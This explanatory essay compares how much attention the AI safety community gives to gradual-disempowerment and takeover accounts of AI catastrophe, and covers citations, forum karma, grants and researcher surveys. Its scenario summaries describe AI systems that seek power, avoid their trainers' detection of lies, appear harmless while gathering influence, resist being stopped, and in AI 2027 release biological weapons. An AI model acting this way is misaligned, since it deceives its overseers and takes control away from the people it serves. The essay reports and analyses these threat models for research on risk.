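# How much attention the AI safety community gives to gradual-failure and takeover accounts of AI catastrophe

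## What are takeover accounts and gradual-failure accounts?

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Much of the field concerns the worst case, an existential catastrophe, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction, as well as a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their own affairs. Writers in the field describe two main ways AI could cause such a catastrophe. In a takeover account, AI systems seize control from humans through a recognisable event or campaign. In a gradual-failure account, human influence erodes through many small steps, and no single event decides the outcome.

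The AI safety community consists of the researchers, organisations, forums and funders whose stated aim is to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. Some researchers work on safety teams at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and others work in university groups or at independent institutes such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Foundations such as Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025) fund much of the work. Much of the discussion happens on three linked websites, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum, where some of the field's best-known texts first appeared.

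This community has no clear boundary. Kasirzadeh (2024) notes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that prominent voices such as Ord, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky often subscribe to rationalism (a movement for more rigorous reasoning), effective altruism (which asks where money and effort do the most good) or longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the far future). Scholars of AI's social harms may find these outlooks objectionable or irrelevant. A sociologist who studies automated surveillance may therefore describe much the same erosion of human influence as a gradual-failure account does without belonging to the community.

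### Takeover accounts

The takeover account took its standard form in *Superintelligence* (2014), by Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford. Its argument rests on two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that a system's level of intelligence does not fix its final goals, so a machine far more intelligent than any human could still have a trivial or harmful goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that systems with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Bostrom's best-known illustration, which predates the book, is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. Without malice, it removes the humans who might switch it off and turns the matter they depend on into paperclips. Bostrom also discussed at length the case in which one AI project gets so far ahead that it, or the machine it has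 built, could dominate the world.

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, kept the core of this argument and dropped several of its assumptions. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, laid it out as six claims about the world by 2070, each conditional on the ones before:

1. People will be able to build, at a bearable cost, AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over humans would do for those plans.
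2. They will have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
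6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith assigned each claim a rough probability and arrived at about 5 per cent overall, which he raised to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. The argument does not depend on a sudden leap in AI ability or a single dominant machine. Carlsmith compares humanity's position to that of chimpanzees, which have no say in how the world is run even though no single human or institution rules it.

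Carlsmith thought people might well notice early failures and correct them, but saw reasons for doubt. Penalising a system for lying may teach it only to avoid the lies its trainers can detect. A more capable system will also be better at judging which attempts to seize power would fail, so warnings may become rare as the danger grows. Some companies and governments may continue despite the warnings, much as countries have with climate change, which remains unsolved even though a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s.

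*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed takeover account. It is a scenario written as a story about an invented American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 onwards. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher and Eli Lifland is a forecaster; the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it readable. In the story, OpenBrain uses each AI model to speed up the research that produces the next. With a model named Agent-1, the company makes progress in algorithms 50 per cent faster than it would without AI, and Agent-1's successor triples the pace. During 2027, the models go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at every task.

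The story has two endings. In the "slowdown" ending, as AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) recounts, OpenBrain learns that its most capable model is misaligned, meaning it has aims its makers did not intend, and shuts it down. In the "race" ending, the company wrongly believes it has solved the problem. An AI called Consensus-1 covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and in mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons against the people still in its way. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, quoted that passage in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He objected that only one side in the story gets the new powers, and that humans with capable AI of their own would be much harder to kill. Kokotajlo answered, in the comments under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, that in the race ending nobody finds out in time how to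 make an AI loyal to anyone. They disagree about whether people will have trustworthy AI to defend themselves with.

*AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and aimed for predictive accuracy, but its writers added in November 2025 that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI and that their medians were somewhat later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI risk research, Lifland said that a vague forecast is more likely to come true, while a detailed one gives people something specific to examine even if it is improbable. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* treats the race ending, the grim branch of the story, as the only realistic path in the scenario.

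### Gradual-failure accounts

Slow routes to catastrophe are also an old idea in this literature. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom listed the erosion of human values by evolutionary development as an existential risk (cited in Kulveit, Douglas et al., *Gradual Disempowerment*, 2025). *Superintelligence* itself has a passage about a civilisation that keeps growing after it no longer contains any conscious beings.

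Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave the gradual-failure account its first well-known statement in March 2019, in *What failure looks like*. The post sets aside the image of a malicious machine that takes its makers by surprise. Part I is about the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. For example, trial and error can find ways to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't establish whether Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants, because no quick test exists for that. Machine learning widens the gap because it can search vast numbers of strategies for the ones that score best on any measurable goal. In this scenario, companies keep raising profits, but increasingly by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces raise the public's sense of security, partly by hiding their failures.

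For a time people repair the measures as they fail. Then the repairs become too complex for human reasoning, and people hand them over too, to systems that optimise for something measurable. Many people get richer meanwhile, so educated people can honestly disagree about whether anything is wrong. Christiano thought there might never be a consensus that a failure had occurred. Human intentions end up as one minor force among many, which he called "going out with a whimper".

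Andrew Critch, a mathematician and former research fellow at MIRI, attributed catastrophe to competition rather than measurement. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a hypothetical "production web". Companies adopt software that manages staff better than managers do, and those that hold back fall behind. The automated companies trade increasingly with one another in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing, until together they can run without anyone else. Within a few years most of them have replaced all their human workers, on generous terms. They sell people plentiful cheap goods, so regulators struggle to show harm to consumers. By the time everyone agrees that the companies do not serve human interests, people depend on them too heavily to stop them, and the companies use up the farmland, drinking water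 and oxygen that humans need and machines do not.

Critch then retold the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate to avoid falling behind, and it ends the same way each time. Competitive pressure drives the outcome no matter who takes each step, and this is what Critch meant by a "robust agent-agnostic process". A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example, because if one person is distracted, the rest keep going. Aligning or shutting down one company's AI would therefore not halt the production web. Critch compared the idea with what Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe call structural risk, which is harm that arises from how many people, organisations and AI systems interact, with no single one of them at fault.

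Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, draws the contrast as one between two hypotheses about existential risk from AI. On the "decisive" hypothesis, the risk comes from abrupt, large-scale events. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, it comes from smaller disruptions that build up and weaken society until a triggering event causes an irrecoverable collapse. The paper illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040, when fabricated media have wrecked public debate, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and democracies have adopted the surveillance practices of autocracies. A cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

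This scenario ends with an event, a blackout, so it fits the definition of a gradual-failure account a little awkwardly. It still counts as one, since the blackout is fatal only because of earlier damage. Kasirzadeh also considered the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replied that the modern world is far more tightly connected, citing the spread of COVID-19. The pandemic showed how fast harm can travel, but the world recovered from it, so it supports only half of the reply.

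### Gradual disempowerment, step by step

The best-known gradual-failure account since 2025 is gradual disempowerment, in which economies, states and cultures stop serving people once they no longer need human participation. Jan Kulveit of Charles University in Prague, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors described it in a long paper in January 2025. The same six published a position paper, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July.

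They start by asking why large institutions serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people control them deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that these systems have never been able to run without people, a dependence that is easy to overlook because it has always been there. Firms need workers, and wages turn workers into customers. In the United States, labour receives around 60 per cent of GDP, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so even a dictator has to keep enough of them content. Ideologies need living believers, and those that ruin their believers tend to die out with them.

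In gradual-failure accounts, people could lose control as AI takes over more of what they do. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and people moved on to others, but AI may come to substitute for human thought in nearly all tasks. Firms that keep a person in charge of every decision will lose ground to firms that don't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. Individuals may find AI companions more patient than most people. No one needs to intend this loss of control, and no AI system needs to seek power.

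In a gradual failure, wages shrink as a share of income, and production follows human wants less closely. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. The paper's example is states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their people. Protest becomes less effective because automated police and soldiers cannot refuse orders as human ones can. In culture, ideas can spread among AI systems even if they harm every human who holds them, which removes a limit on how destructive an ideology can become.

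Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of human disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, with cheap services and low crime, but they no longer direct much of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to obtain land, energy or food because other uses of these resources pay better. Kulveit and colleagues think absolute disempowerment could plausibly lead to human extinction.

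The state can regulate the market, and public opinion can restrain the state, but *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the same channels also carry harmful influence. Tobacco companies, for instance, spent decades using their money to shape both laws and attitudes. Checks can also move the problem instead of solving it. If a government taxes AI firms and pays every citizen an income, people come to depend on the state for their living just when the state has stopped depending on them. If it regulates culture to protect citizens from manipulation, it gains great power over how they understand the world. And because the incentive to replace people operates in the economy, culture and the state at once, each is likely to be weakening while the others need its help.

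The paper therefore concludes that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough, and it concedes that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome. It supports its argument with economic reasoning and historical comparison. It also proposes measures for telling whether the process is under way, such as AI's share of GDP and the proportion of popular culture that humans create.

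### Where the two kinds run together

Christiano's *What failure looks like* begins with a gradual-failure account and then gives a takeover account set in the same world. Part II supposes that training will sometimes produce systems that seek influence for its own sake, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. At first these systems make themselves useful and look harmless. As people hand over more work, society reaches a point where it could not recover if many automated systems failed together. A war or a serious cyberattack might then set off a cascade of failures that leaves powerful influence-seeking machines in charge. Christiano also described a bloodless version, in which military leaders issue an order and find that nothing happens.

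Speed does not separate the groups either. "Gradual" may mean only a few years, and in one production web in Critch's post, factories tile the Earth little more than a year after the launch of a digital currency. In *AI 2027*, the standard example of a fast takeover, about two and a half years pass between AI surpassing humans at everything and the release of the biological weapons.

Erosion can also make a takeover easier. Carlsmith's list of what a power-seeking system could use includes automated factories, social influence and people willing to work for pay. He noted that such a system could gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services. The more of the economy people have already automated, the more of it the system could reach. On AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI employees, and argued that past that point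 the collective system could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change. Whether to call this a takeover or an erosion depends largely on whether the AI workers ever have to use that power.

The clearest remaining difference is in the remedy. Building machines that do not seek power removes the danger if power-seeking machines are the cause, but if the cause is competition among firms and states, even perfectly obedient machines may leave that competition in place or intensify it. Critch's story is hard to classify this way because the software that runs his companies has opaque objectives that nobody quite chose, so an alignment researcher could read it as an ordinary case of misaligned AI.

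### Power-concentration accounts

In a third kind of account, power concentration, a small group of people uses AI to gain lasting control over everyone else. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials who might refuse to obey, and in both this account and gradual disempowerment, automation could free them from that need. The accounts differ in who gains power. Kulveit and colleagues note that the economic debate has often focused on power gathering in a few human hands, and they also raise the possibility that AI systems gain power at the expense of humans in general.

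Such a concentration could come through a sudden coup or years of growing wealth, so some versions resemble a takeover and others a gradual failure. It can also be part of another account, as in Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario, where the richest 0.1 per cent hold more than 70 per cent of global wealth before the power goes out. Policy writers often list it as a separate problem. The essay covered in Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) lists concentrated AI power in countries and companies alongside loss of control and mass job loss. Because these accounts could fit in either of the other groups, a comparison that counts them separately has to show how its result changes when they are counted in those groups instead.

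## How can attention to the two be compared fairly?

Attention to an account of catastrophe shows in what people do in response to writing about it. Authors cite the text, forum readers vote and comment on it, researchers build agendas around its ideas, and funders pay for work on them. Public records exist for all four activities, but each record has gaps, so a difference between takeover and gradual-failure accounts may come from the records and not from the community's interests.

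### Citations

A citation shows that an author thought a text worth listing, but a citation count doesn't show why. *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (Tahamtan and Bornmann, 2019) reviewed 41 studies and concluded that authors cite for very different reasons, some of them unscientific, and that only a small percentage of citations are influential. The share of critical citations also varied widely. In one study, 3.4 per cent of the passages citing a paper popular with management scholars were critical of it, while in another, of 40 engineering papers, the figure was about 30 per cent. This variation matters less here than it would in a study of agreement, because a critical citation still counts as attention.

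A bigger difficulty is that authors often cite a long work for a single idea. One study in the same review examined 578 passages that cite a book by the organisational theorist Karl Weick, and only 16.6 per cent of them cited it for its most often cited concept. A paper that cites *Superintelligence* for the orthogonality thesis adds to the count for takeover accounts even if it has nothing to do with takeover.

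Citation counts may also be skewed by researchers' use of language models to write papers. In experiments described in *Who Gets Cited?* (2025), language models strongly favoured highly cited work, recent papers and prestigious venues. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), each prompt gave a model a random 30 papers from a fixed set of 120. Every model concentrated its citations on a few papers and kept ignoring others despite dozens of chances to cite them. Human experts given 53 of the same prompts showed no comparable pattern. As more researchers write with these models, famous texts may widen their lead in citations for reasons unrelated to anyone's view of AI risk. That probably helps *Superintelligence* most, though the preference for recent papers from prestigious venues could also help the 2025 conference paper on gradual disempowerment.

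### Forum votes and comments

Karma, the score that readers' votes give a post, roughly measures how much a forum's members want to see more posts like it, but some members' votes count for more. According to a LessWrong guide by jimrandomh and other users, a strong vote from a newcomer is worth 1 point, and one from a member with 500,000 karma is worth 16. *Revisiting the karma system*, a complaint on the EA Forum, argues that this lets a fairly small number of people decide what gets seen and so worsens groupthink. Defenders reply that the scale is close to logarithmic. On LessWrong, a member needs twenty times as much karma for a 16-point strong vote as for a 10-point one. Either way, karma favours the tastes of established members.

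A post's subject also distorts its karma score. *Forum karma overrates some posts* argues that posts about the community get more votes than their value warrants, which would inflate the score of, for example, a post about the field's neglect of gradual failure. Comment counts have a different flaw, because two people arguing at length can leave as many comments as forty readers who comment once each. They do show that a text gave people something to argue about, and a detailed scenario with dates, such as *AI 2027*, gives people more to argue about than a general argument about institutions does.

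LessWrong partly corrects for early enthusiasm with an annual review, in which members reassess posts after at least a year. The review can't correct for what happens on other sites, and *The 2023 LessWrong Review* acknowledges that a lot of research on existential safety appears elsewhere.

### Places in research agendas

A research agenda is a stronger sign of uptake than a vote because it shows what people plan to work on. The most detailed recent list of agendas is the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, in which the consultancy Arb Research sorts about 800 links into some 70 agendas. Its reviewers spent about two hours on each entry. After publication, a commenter found that three outputs listed under one agenda had invented titles, apparently generated by a language model, so anyone counting entries should check them first.

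The map's scope matters more than its errors. Its companion page, *Methodology*, explains that the map leaves out policy, strategy, resilience and indirect risk, and mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems people can already write a paper about. Much of the work on gradual failure concerns economies, states and culture, so the map would contain little of it even if the community did a great deal. The reviewers warn that an omission is not strong evidence against a paper or researcher.

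Counting agendas also gives a large programme and a tiny one the same weight. The review lists 57 outputs for one agenda, attacking current models to see how they behave, and 2 for another, building AI that predicts without acting. Its editors also reorganised the categories between 2024 and 2025, so a change in the number of agendas may come from the reorganisation. Coefficient Giving funded the review, so its list of agendas isn't wholly independent of the grant record.

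### Grant money

Grants show what funders chose to spend money on, but the public record is incomplete. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of the field's funders, notes that Coefficient Giving's database omits a $160 million grant announced in July 2026. Funders also change the dates and categories of grants after publishing them. When one funder gives money to another that makes its own grants, the same dollars can appear twice.

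The amount of funding a topic receives depends on what the work costs as well as on how much it interests funders. Experiments on large models need computing power and engineers, while a historian studying the state may need only a salary, so the same number of projects can produce very different totals. Grants for general support are even harder to interpret, because the recipient decides later how to spend them.

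### Age, indexing and overlap

*Superintelligence* had more than ten years to gather citations before *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared. A fairer method is to compare texts at the same age, for example by counting the citations each received in its first 18 months. Riedel and Deibel could not do this in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, an earlier attempt to count research on the safety of transformative AI, because their tool collected citation totals from Google Scholar without dates. They also warned that citations measure how much a work is discussed, which is a poor guide to its importance.

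On the forums, age tends to have the opposite effect. Karma has inflated over time, so a recent post can outscore an equally popular old one. Old posts catch up a little when newer ones link to them. A commenter on *Getting a feel for changes of karma and controversy* recalled a 2015 post that stayed near 10 points for most of its life and then rose to 59 within a couple of years. Comparing each post with others from the same month removes some of the distortion, but it doesn't correct for votes that arrived late.

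Counts can also depend on which index is used. Google Scholar has far wider coverage than its rivals, with about 389 million records against 72 million for Scopus, according to the review *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (2022). The choice hardly matters for most academic subjects, because the counts correlate almost perfectly, but AI safety is unusual in how many of its central texts are not academic papers. Google Scholar's *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters* limit the index to sites that consist mainly of scholarly articles, which excludes forums. This restriction doesn't clearly favour either side, since *AI 2027* is a website and the best-known gradual-failure accounts by Christiano and Critch began as forum posts.

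Leaving out blog posts can reverse a trend. Riedel and Deibel's count of formal technical papers from safety organisations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020. When they included blog posts, their count of technical work rose from 125 to 161 over the same period. They trusted neither trend because their coverage of blog posts was haphazard.

The comparison also depends on where the field's boundary is drawn. Roytburg (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 conference papers into safety, ethics and a mixed group, and found that about 83 per cent of the connections in the network stayed within one side. A count limited to the safety community is right for measuring that community's own attention, but it will miss whatever the ethics side writes about the erosion of human influence, so it doesn't represent all research on the subject.

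Some work also concerns both accounts, and a better database would not remove this overlap. Christiano's two-part post belongs in both categories. The GTR AI Safety Fund, a German grant programme, invites work on loss of control, power concentration and AI's gradual effects on human development in a single call.

### Sorting the items and bounding the share

A simple way to handle overlap is to classify each paper, post, agenda or grant as takeover, gradual, power-concentration or shared. Shared items apply to both takeover and gradual accounts, and include work on AI catastrophe in general. Items unrelated to AI catastrophe are not counted.

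Aid agencies have sorted projects in a similar way for more than twenty years. The OECD's *Reporting Rio markers and Environmental-related development finance* (2026) describes a system in which donors mark an environmental goal as a project's principal objective, a significant objective, or not targeted. They judge by the project's stated purpose and ignore its useful side effects. For example, a programme that prepares hospitals for diseases made more common by climate change qualifies as climate adaptation, but one that improves treatment of the same diseases without reference to climate does not.

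The same rule suits AI safety, where almost any research might help with almost any risk. A grant to detect lying in language models counts as takeover work if its stated aim is to catch systems that seek power, even though honest models might also slow the erosion of human influence. Critch's production web counts as gradual-failure work because he wrote it to show how competition alone could lead to catastrophe. The rule has a weakness, since applicants may describe their work in whatever terms they expect a funder to like.

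The gradual share then has a lower bound that counts only the explicitly gradual items and an upper bound that adds all the shared ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 of 100 grants are explicitly gradual, 25 are shared and 65 are takeover. The gradual share lies between 10 and 35 per cent, and the takeover share between 65 and 90 per cent. The upper bounds add up to more than 100 per cent because both include the shared grants. The US National Institutes of Health accept the same overlap in *Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)* (2026), where a project can appear under several diseases, so the columns don't sum to total spending.

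The invented set has no power-concentration grants. If 5 of the 65 takeover grants were about small groups of people seizing power, the gradual share would stay at 10 to 35 per cent with those 5 counted as takeover, or rise to 15 to 40 per cent with them counted as gradual. If the original grants were weighted by money, with each gradual grant worth $50,000 and every other grant $200,000, the gradual share would be about 3 to 30 per cent.

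The range is more transparent than a single figure, though harder to quote, because it shows the disagreement about how to divide shared items. Climate donors often produce a single figure by counting a fixed fraction of each partly relevant project. OECD's *Results of the survey on the coefficients* (2024) found that most donors using fixed fractions chose between 30 and 50 per cent, while Czechia, Iceland, Poland and Slovenia counted such projects in full. Counting 30 per cent of each of the 25 shared grants gives a gradual share of 17.5 per cent, counting 50 per cent gives 22.5, and counting them in full gives 35. The ONE Campaign, which tracks climate finance, uses 40 per cent and calls it "quite arbitrary" in *The Climate Finance Files Methodology*. The range covers only doubt about how to divide the shared items, so it isn't a margin of error. Misclassified items add further doubt,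 which two people could estimate by sorting the same items independently.

### What the share should be compared with

Whether 10 to 35 per cent is too little depends on what the share ought to be. The table compares this invented range with several possible answers. All except the equal split start from an invented 20 per cent probability that an AI catastrophe would be gradual if one happened.

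| Benchmark | Target gradual share | Verdict on a share of 10 to 35 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50% | Too low |
| Match the credence | 20% | Undecided |
| Adjusted, if effort on gradual failure does a quarter as much good | 6% | Too high |
| Adjusted, if effort on gradual failure does three times as much good | 43% | Too low |

An equal split needs no estimates, but it depends on how many categories there are. If power concentration were added as a third category, an equal share would be 33 per cent, which falls inside the range, and the verdict would change from too low to undecided with the same grants.

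Matching attention to credence takes account of what people believe about the risks, but the result depends on how the shared grants are counted. If none of them counts towards gradual failure, the community gives it half the attention that its credence suggests. If all of them do, it gives nearly twice as much. Counting 40 per cent of them would make the match exact, but that fraction is arbitrary, and the exact match is a good reason to distrust it here. The credence also has to be conditional on a catastrophe, as in the table. A researcher who puts 5 per cent on gradual catastrophe and 20 per cent on takeover holds a conditional credence of 20 per cent in gradual catastrophe, since 5 is a fifth of 25. Surveys would be needed to find researchers' actual credences.

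Even a correct credence doesn't settle where the next hour or dollar should go. The NIH prints deaths and prevalence beside its spending on diseases, but cautions that the best way to understand the burden of a disease is to look at several measures in context. A large risk may offer little useful work, and some work is worth doing early. The adjusted benchmark allows for both with a multiplier, k, for how much more good the same effort does on gradual failure than on takeover, relative to the size of each risk. If p is the credence in gradual failure, then:

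target gradual share = (p × k) / (p × k + 1 − p)

If p is 0.2 and k is 3, the target is 0.6 divided by 1.4, or 43 per cent. The formula gives the best split if each doubling of effort on a risk does the same amount of further good, because at that split the last dollar does as much good on either risk. When k is 1, the target equals the credence, p.

People who agree about p can still disagree widely about k. Kulveit and colleagues concede that there is no plan against gradual disempowerment, which suggests that k is low, at least for now. But if people agree about the danger only when it is too late to act, as in Critch's story, early work is worth much more than late work, and k could be high.

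## What do AI safety researchers say about the two risks?

Few surveys measure how likely researchers think each kind of catastrophe is. Most ask how likely an AI catastrophe is, but not how it would happen. The newest ask where extra money and effort should go. The most direct attempt to compare scenarios dates from August 2020, more than four years before the paper on gradual disempowerment.

### Credences in 2020

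Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, reported the answers of 75 researchers out of 135 they had approached, at organisations that included MIRI, Open Philanthropy and several university centres. They asked each researcher to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, and then to give the probability that each of these scenarios was responsible:

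- A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world. The survey called this scenario "Superintelligence", after Bostrom's book.
- Several AI systems that training has accidentally taught to seek influence fail catastrophically, as in Part II of Christiano's post.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure in place of the ones people care about, and humans permanently lose some influence over the future, as in Part I of the same post.
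- AI developments worsen a war between humans, and the war causes the catastrophe.
- Someone misuses AI intentionally, outside such a war.
- Something else happens.

The five named scenarios had medians between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and "something else" had the highest median, at 20 per cent. The averages were 16 per cent for both "Superintelligence" and Part II, and 18 per cent for Part I, the only clearly gradual option. So researchers gave gradual failure about as much credence as either takeover scenario. If effort on either risk did equal good for its size (a k of 1), the target gradual share would be 36 per cent, since the gradual scenario received 18 of the 50 points given to these three.

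That figure is very uncertain. The median respondent rated their own confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant choosing answers at random. A quarter of respondents gave "Superintelligence" 5 per cent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 per cent or more. Every scenario received 70 per cent or more from at least one respondent. When a reader tried to use the results to prioritise research fields, Clarke replied that the scenarios overlap and that no field corresponds to just one of them. Better cooperation between AI developers, for example, might make both war and misaligned AI less likely.

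The wording could have made the gradual figure too high or too low. Clarke and colleagues excluded from Part I any case in which one of the two takeover scenarios also occurred, so a gradual loss of human influence that ended in a seizure of power counted as takeover. But they set a lower bar for Part I, which required humans to lose only "some" influence, while Part II required extinction or the loss of all influence. Part I is also specifically about bad measures, so a researcher who worried about competition between automated companies would have had to choose "something else". No named option covered that worry, since Critch did not publish the production web until 2021. Some of the scenarios that respondents described under "something else" were variations on the named ones, and most had no public write-up.

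Clarke and colleagues also found that 69 per cent of respondents had lowered their probability for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field. They suggested that these researchers might now expect another scenario to happen first, and might still find the premises of the original story plausible. The result is good evidence that confidence in the classic takeover account had fallen by 2020. It doesn't show that the probability shifted to gradual failure, because it could have shifted to war, misuse or the other takeover scenario.

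Even these surveyors grouped gradual failure (Part I) with the two takeover scenarios, as cases in which powerful misaligned AI takes control of the future. They reported that the median respondent gave the three together 50 per cent.

### Interviews and broader surveys

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe and how that would most likely happen. Takeover by a misaligned system was the most common answer. Seven interviewees accepted that story to some degree and two explicitly rejected it. The other eight may have had no strong view or may not have been asked about it, because McLean did not raise every topic in every interview.

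At least three interviewees described something closer to gradual failure. Daniel Filan, who hosts the AXRP podcast, imagined an economy in which AI systems run the factories with little human input, until it no longer makes sense for people to be in charge and humans end up in something like a wildlife preserve. Gillian Hadfield worried that AI systems embedded in banking and law might not follow society's rules, and that people would then stop trusting the institutions using them. Alex Turner, one of the two who rejected the takeover story, expected some mix of job losses, shifts in wealth and a gradual loss of human control.

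Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at about 1 per cent. She was more worried about permanent, extreme inequality, which she put at about 5 per cent. There are seven takeover accounts and four gradual ones if her power-concentration account counts as gradual failure, or eight and three if it counts as takeover. These counts are minimums, and one person can hold more than one view.

McLean often had to press interviewees for a plausible story. This probably favoured takeover, which already has a familiar story, over the view of four interviewees that events would be too complicated to fit any simple one. But nobody McLean approached at MIRI was available, so the sample lacked some of the firmest believers in takeover. McLean also chose interviewees partly for diversity of opinion and warned that they were not necessarily representative. The interviews therefore show that gradual accounts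 had serious supporters in the field before 2025, but not what fraction of the field agreed.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested which arguments about AI risk experts find persuasive. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 took part. Each read one of four randomly assigned texts: a summary of alignment worries by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older warning by Bill Joy that focuses on other technologies, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or, as a baseline, a WIRED article that avoids existential risk. Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing, but no text changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. None of the texts represented gradual failure, so the experiment doesn't show whether experts would find it more or less convincing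 than takeover.

Field's other questions also give respondents little chance to express concern about gradual failure. Respondents rated statements such as "Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives", and Field found that their answers formed two clusters, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Someone who expects perfectly obedient AI to push people out of the economy could agree that AI is a tool and still be very worried. One respondent made a similar point when Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, saying that people think the risk comes from rogue AI, when it comes from "slow structural harms to society that accumulate".

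That is one of ten answers Field printed, so it shows only that at least one respondent holds the view. AI safety researchers made up about 9 per cent of the sample. Their published average ratings are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements.

Other surveys don't make the distinction. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked AI safety researchers how likely an existential catastrophe was from too little technical safety research, and how likely one was from misaligned AI. The medians in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* were 20 and 30 per cent, but neither question separates a sudden failure from a slow one. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 per cent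 of the world's population. This is a good forecasting question because researchers can check a death toll later, but it excludes any future in which people lose control but stay alive. The participants also forecast democratic backsliding, in a separate question.

### The 2026 summit survey

The best recent evidence from inside the community is a survey of people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field. In February 2026, before the meeting, the organisers asked attendees about the size of the risk, the arrival of human-level AI and the use of resources, and later published the answers of the 59 people who agreed to share them.

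The question about risk did not distinguish takeover from gradual failure. It asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100", and the median answer was 25 per cent (the mean was 34). That wording covers both a takeover that kills everyone and a gradual loss of control that leaves people comfortable but powerless. Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment means. One would not count a future in which considered human preferences still had a major influence, even if no present-day humans were around. Another found the idea hard to define and asked how much control most people have over their time even today.

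People can arrive at a high total for quite different reasons, and the summit's question measured only how worried they were. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, put the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent in an interview recorded in August 2025. He argued that this could happen even if AI systems faithfully did what their operators wanted. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who commented under the summit results, gave AI takeover about a 35 per cent chance within ten years and called it the main reason to expect massive loss of life in that time.

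The organisers then asked whether the community working on existential risk should direct more or fewer resources, at the margin, to various risks and fields, on a scale from "much less" (−2) to "much more" (+2). Support was strongest for AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize lasting power, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. It scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents chose more or much more. Work on "better futures", meaning how good the future will be if humanity survives, scored +0.51. Misaligned AI takeover, the subject of most takeover accounts, scored −0.14.

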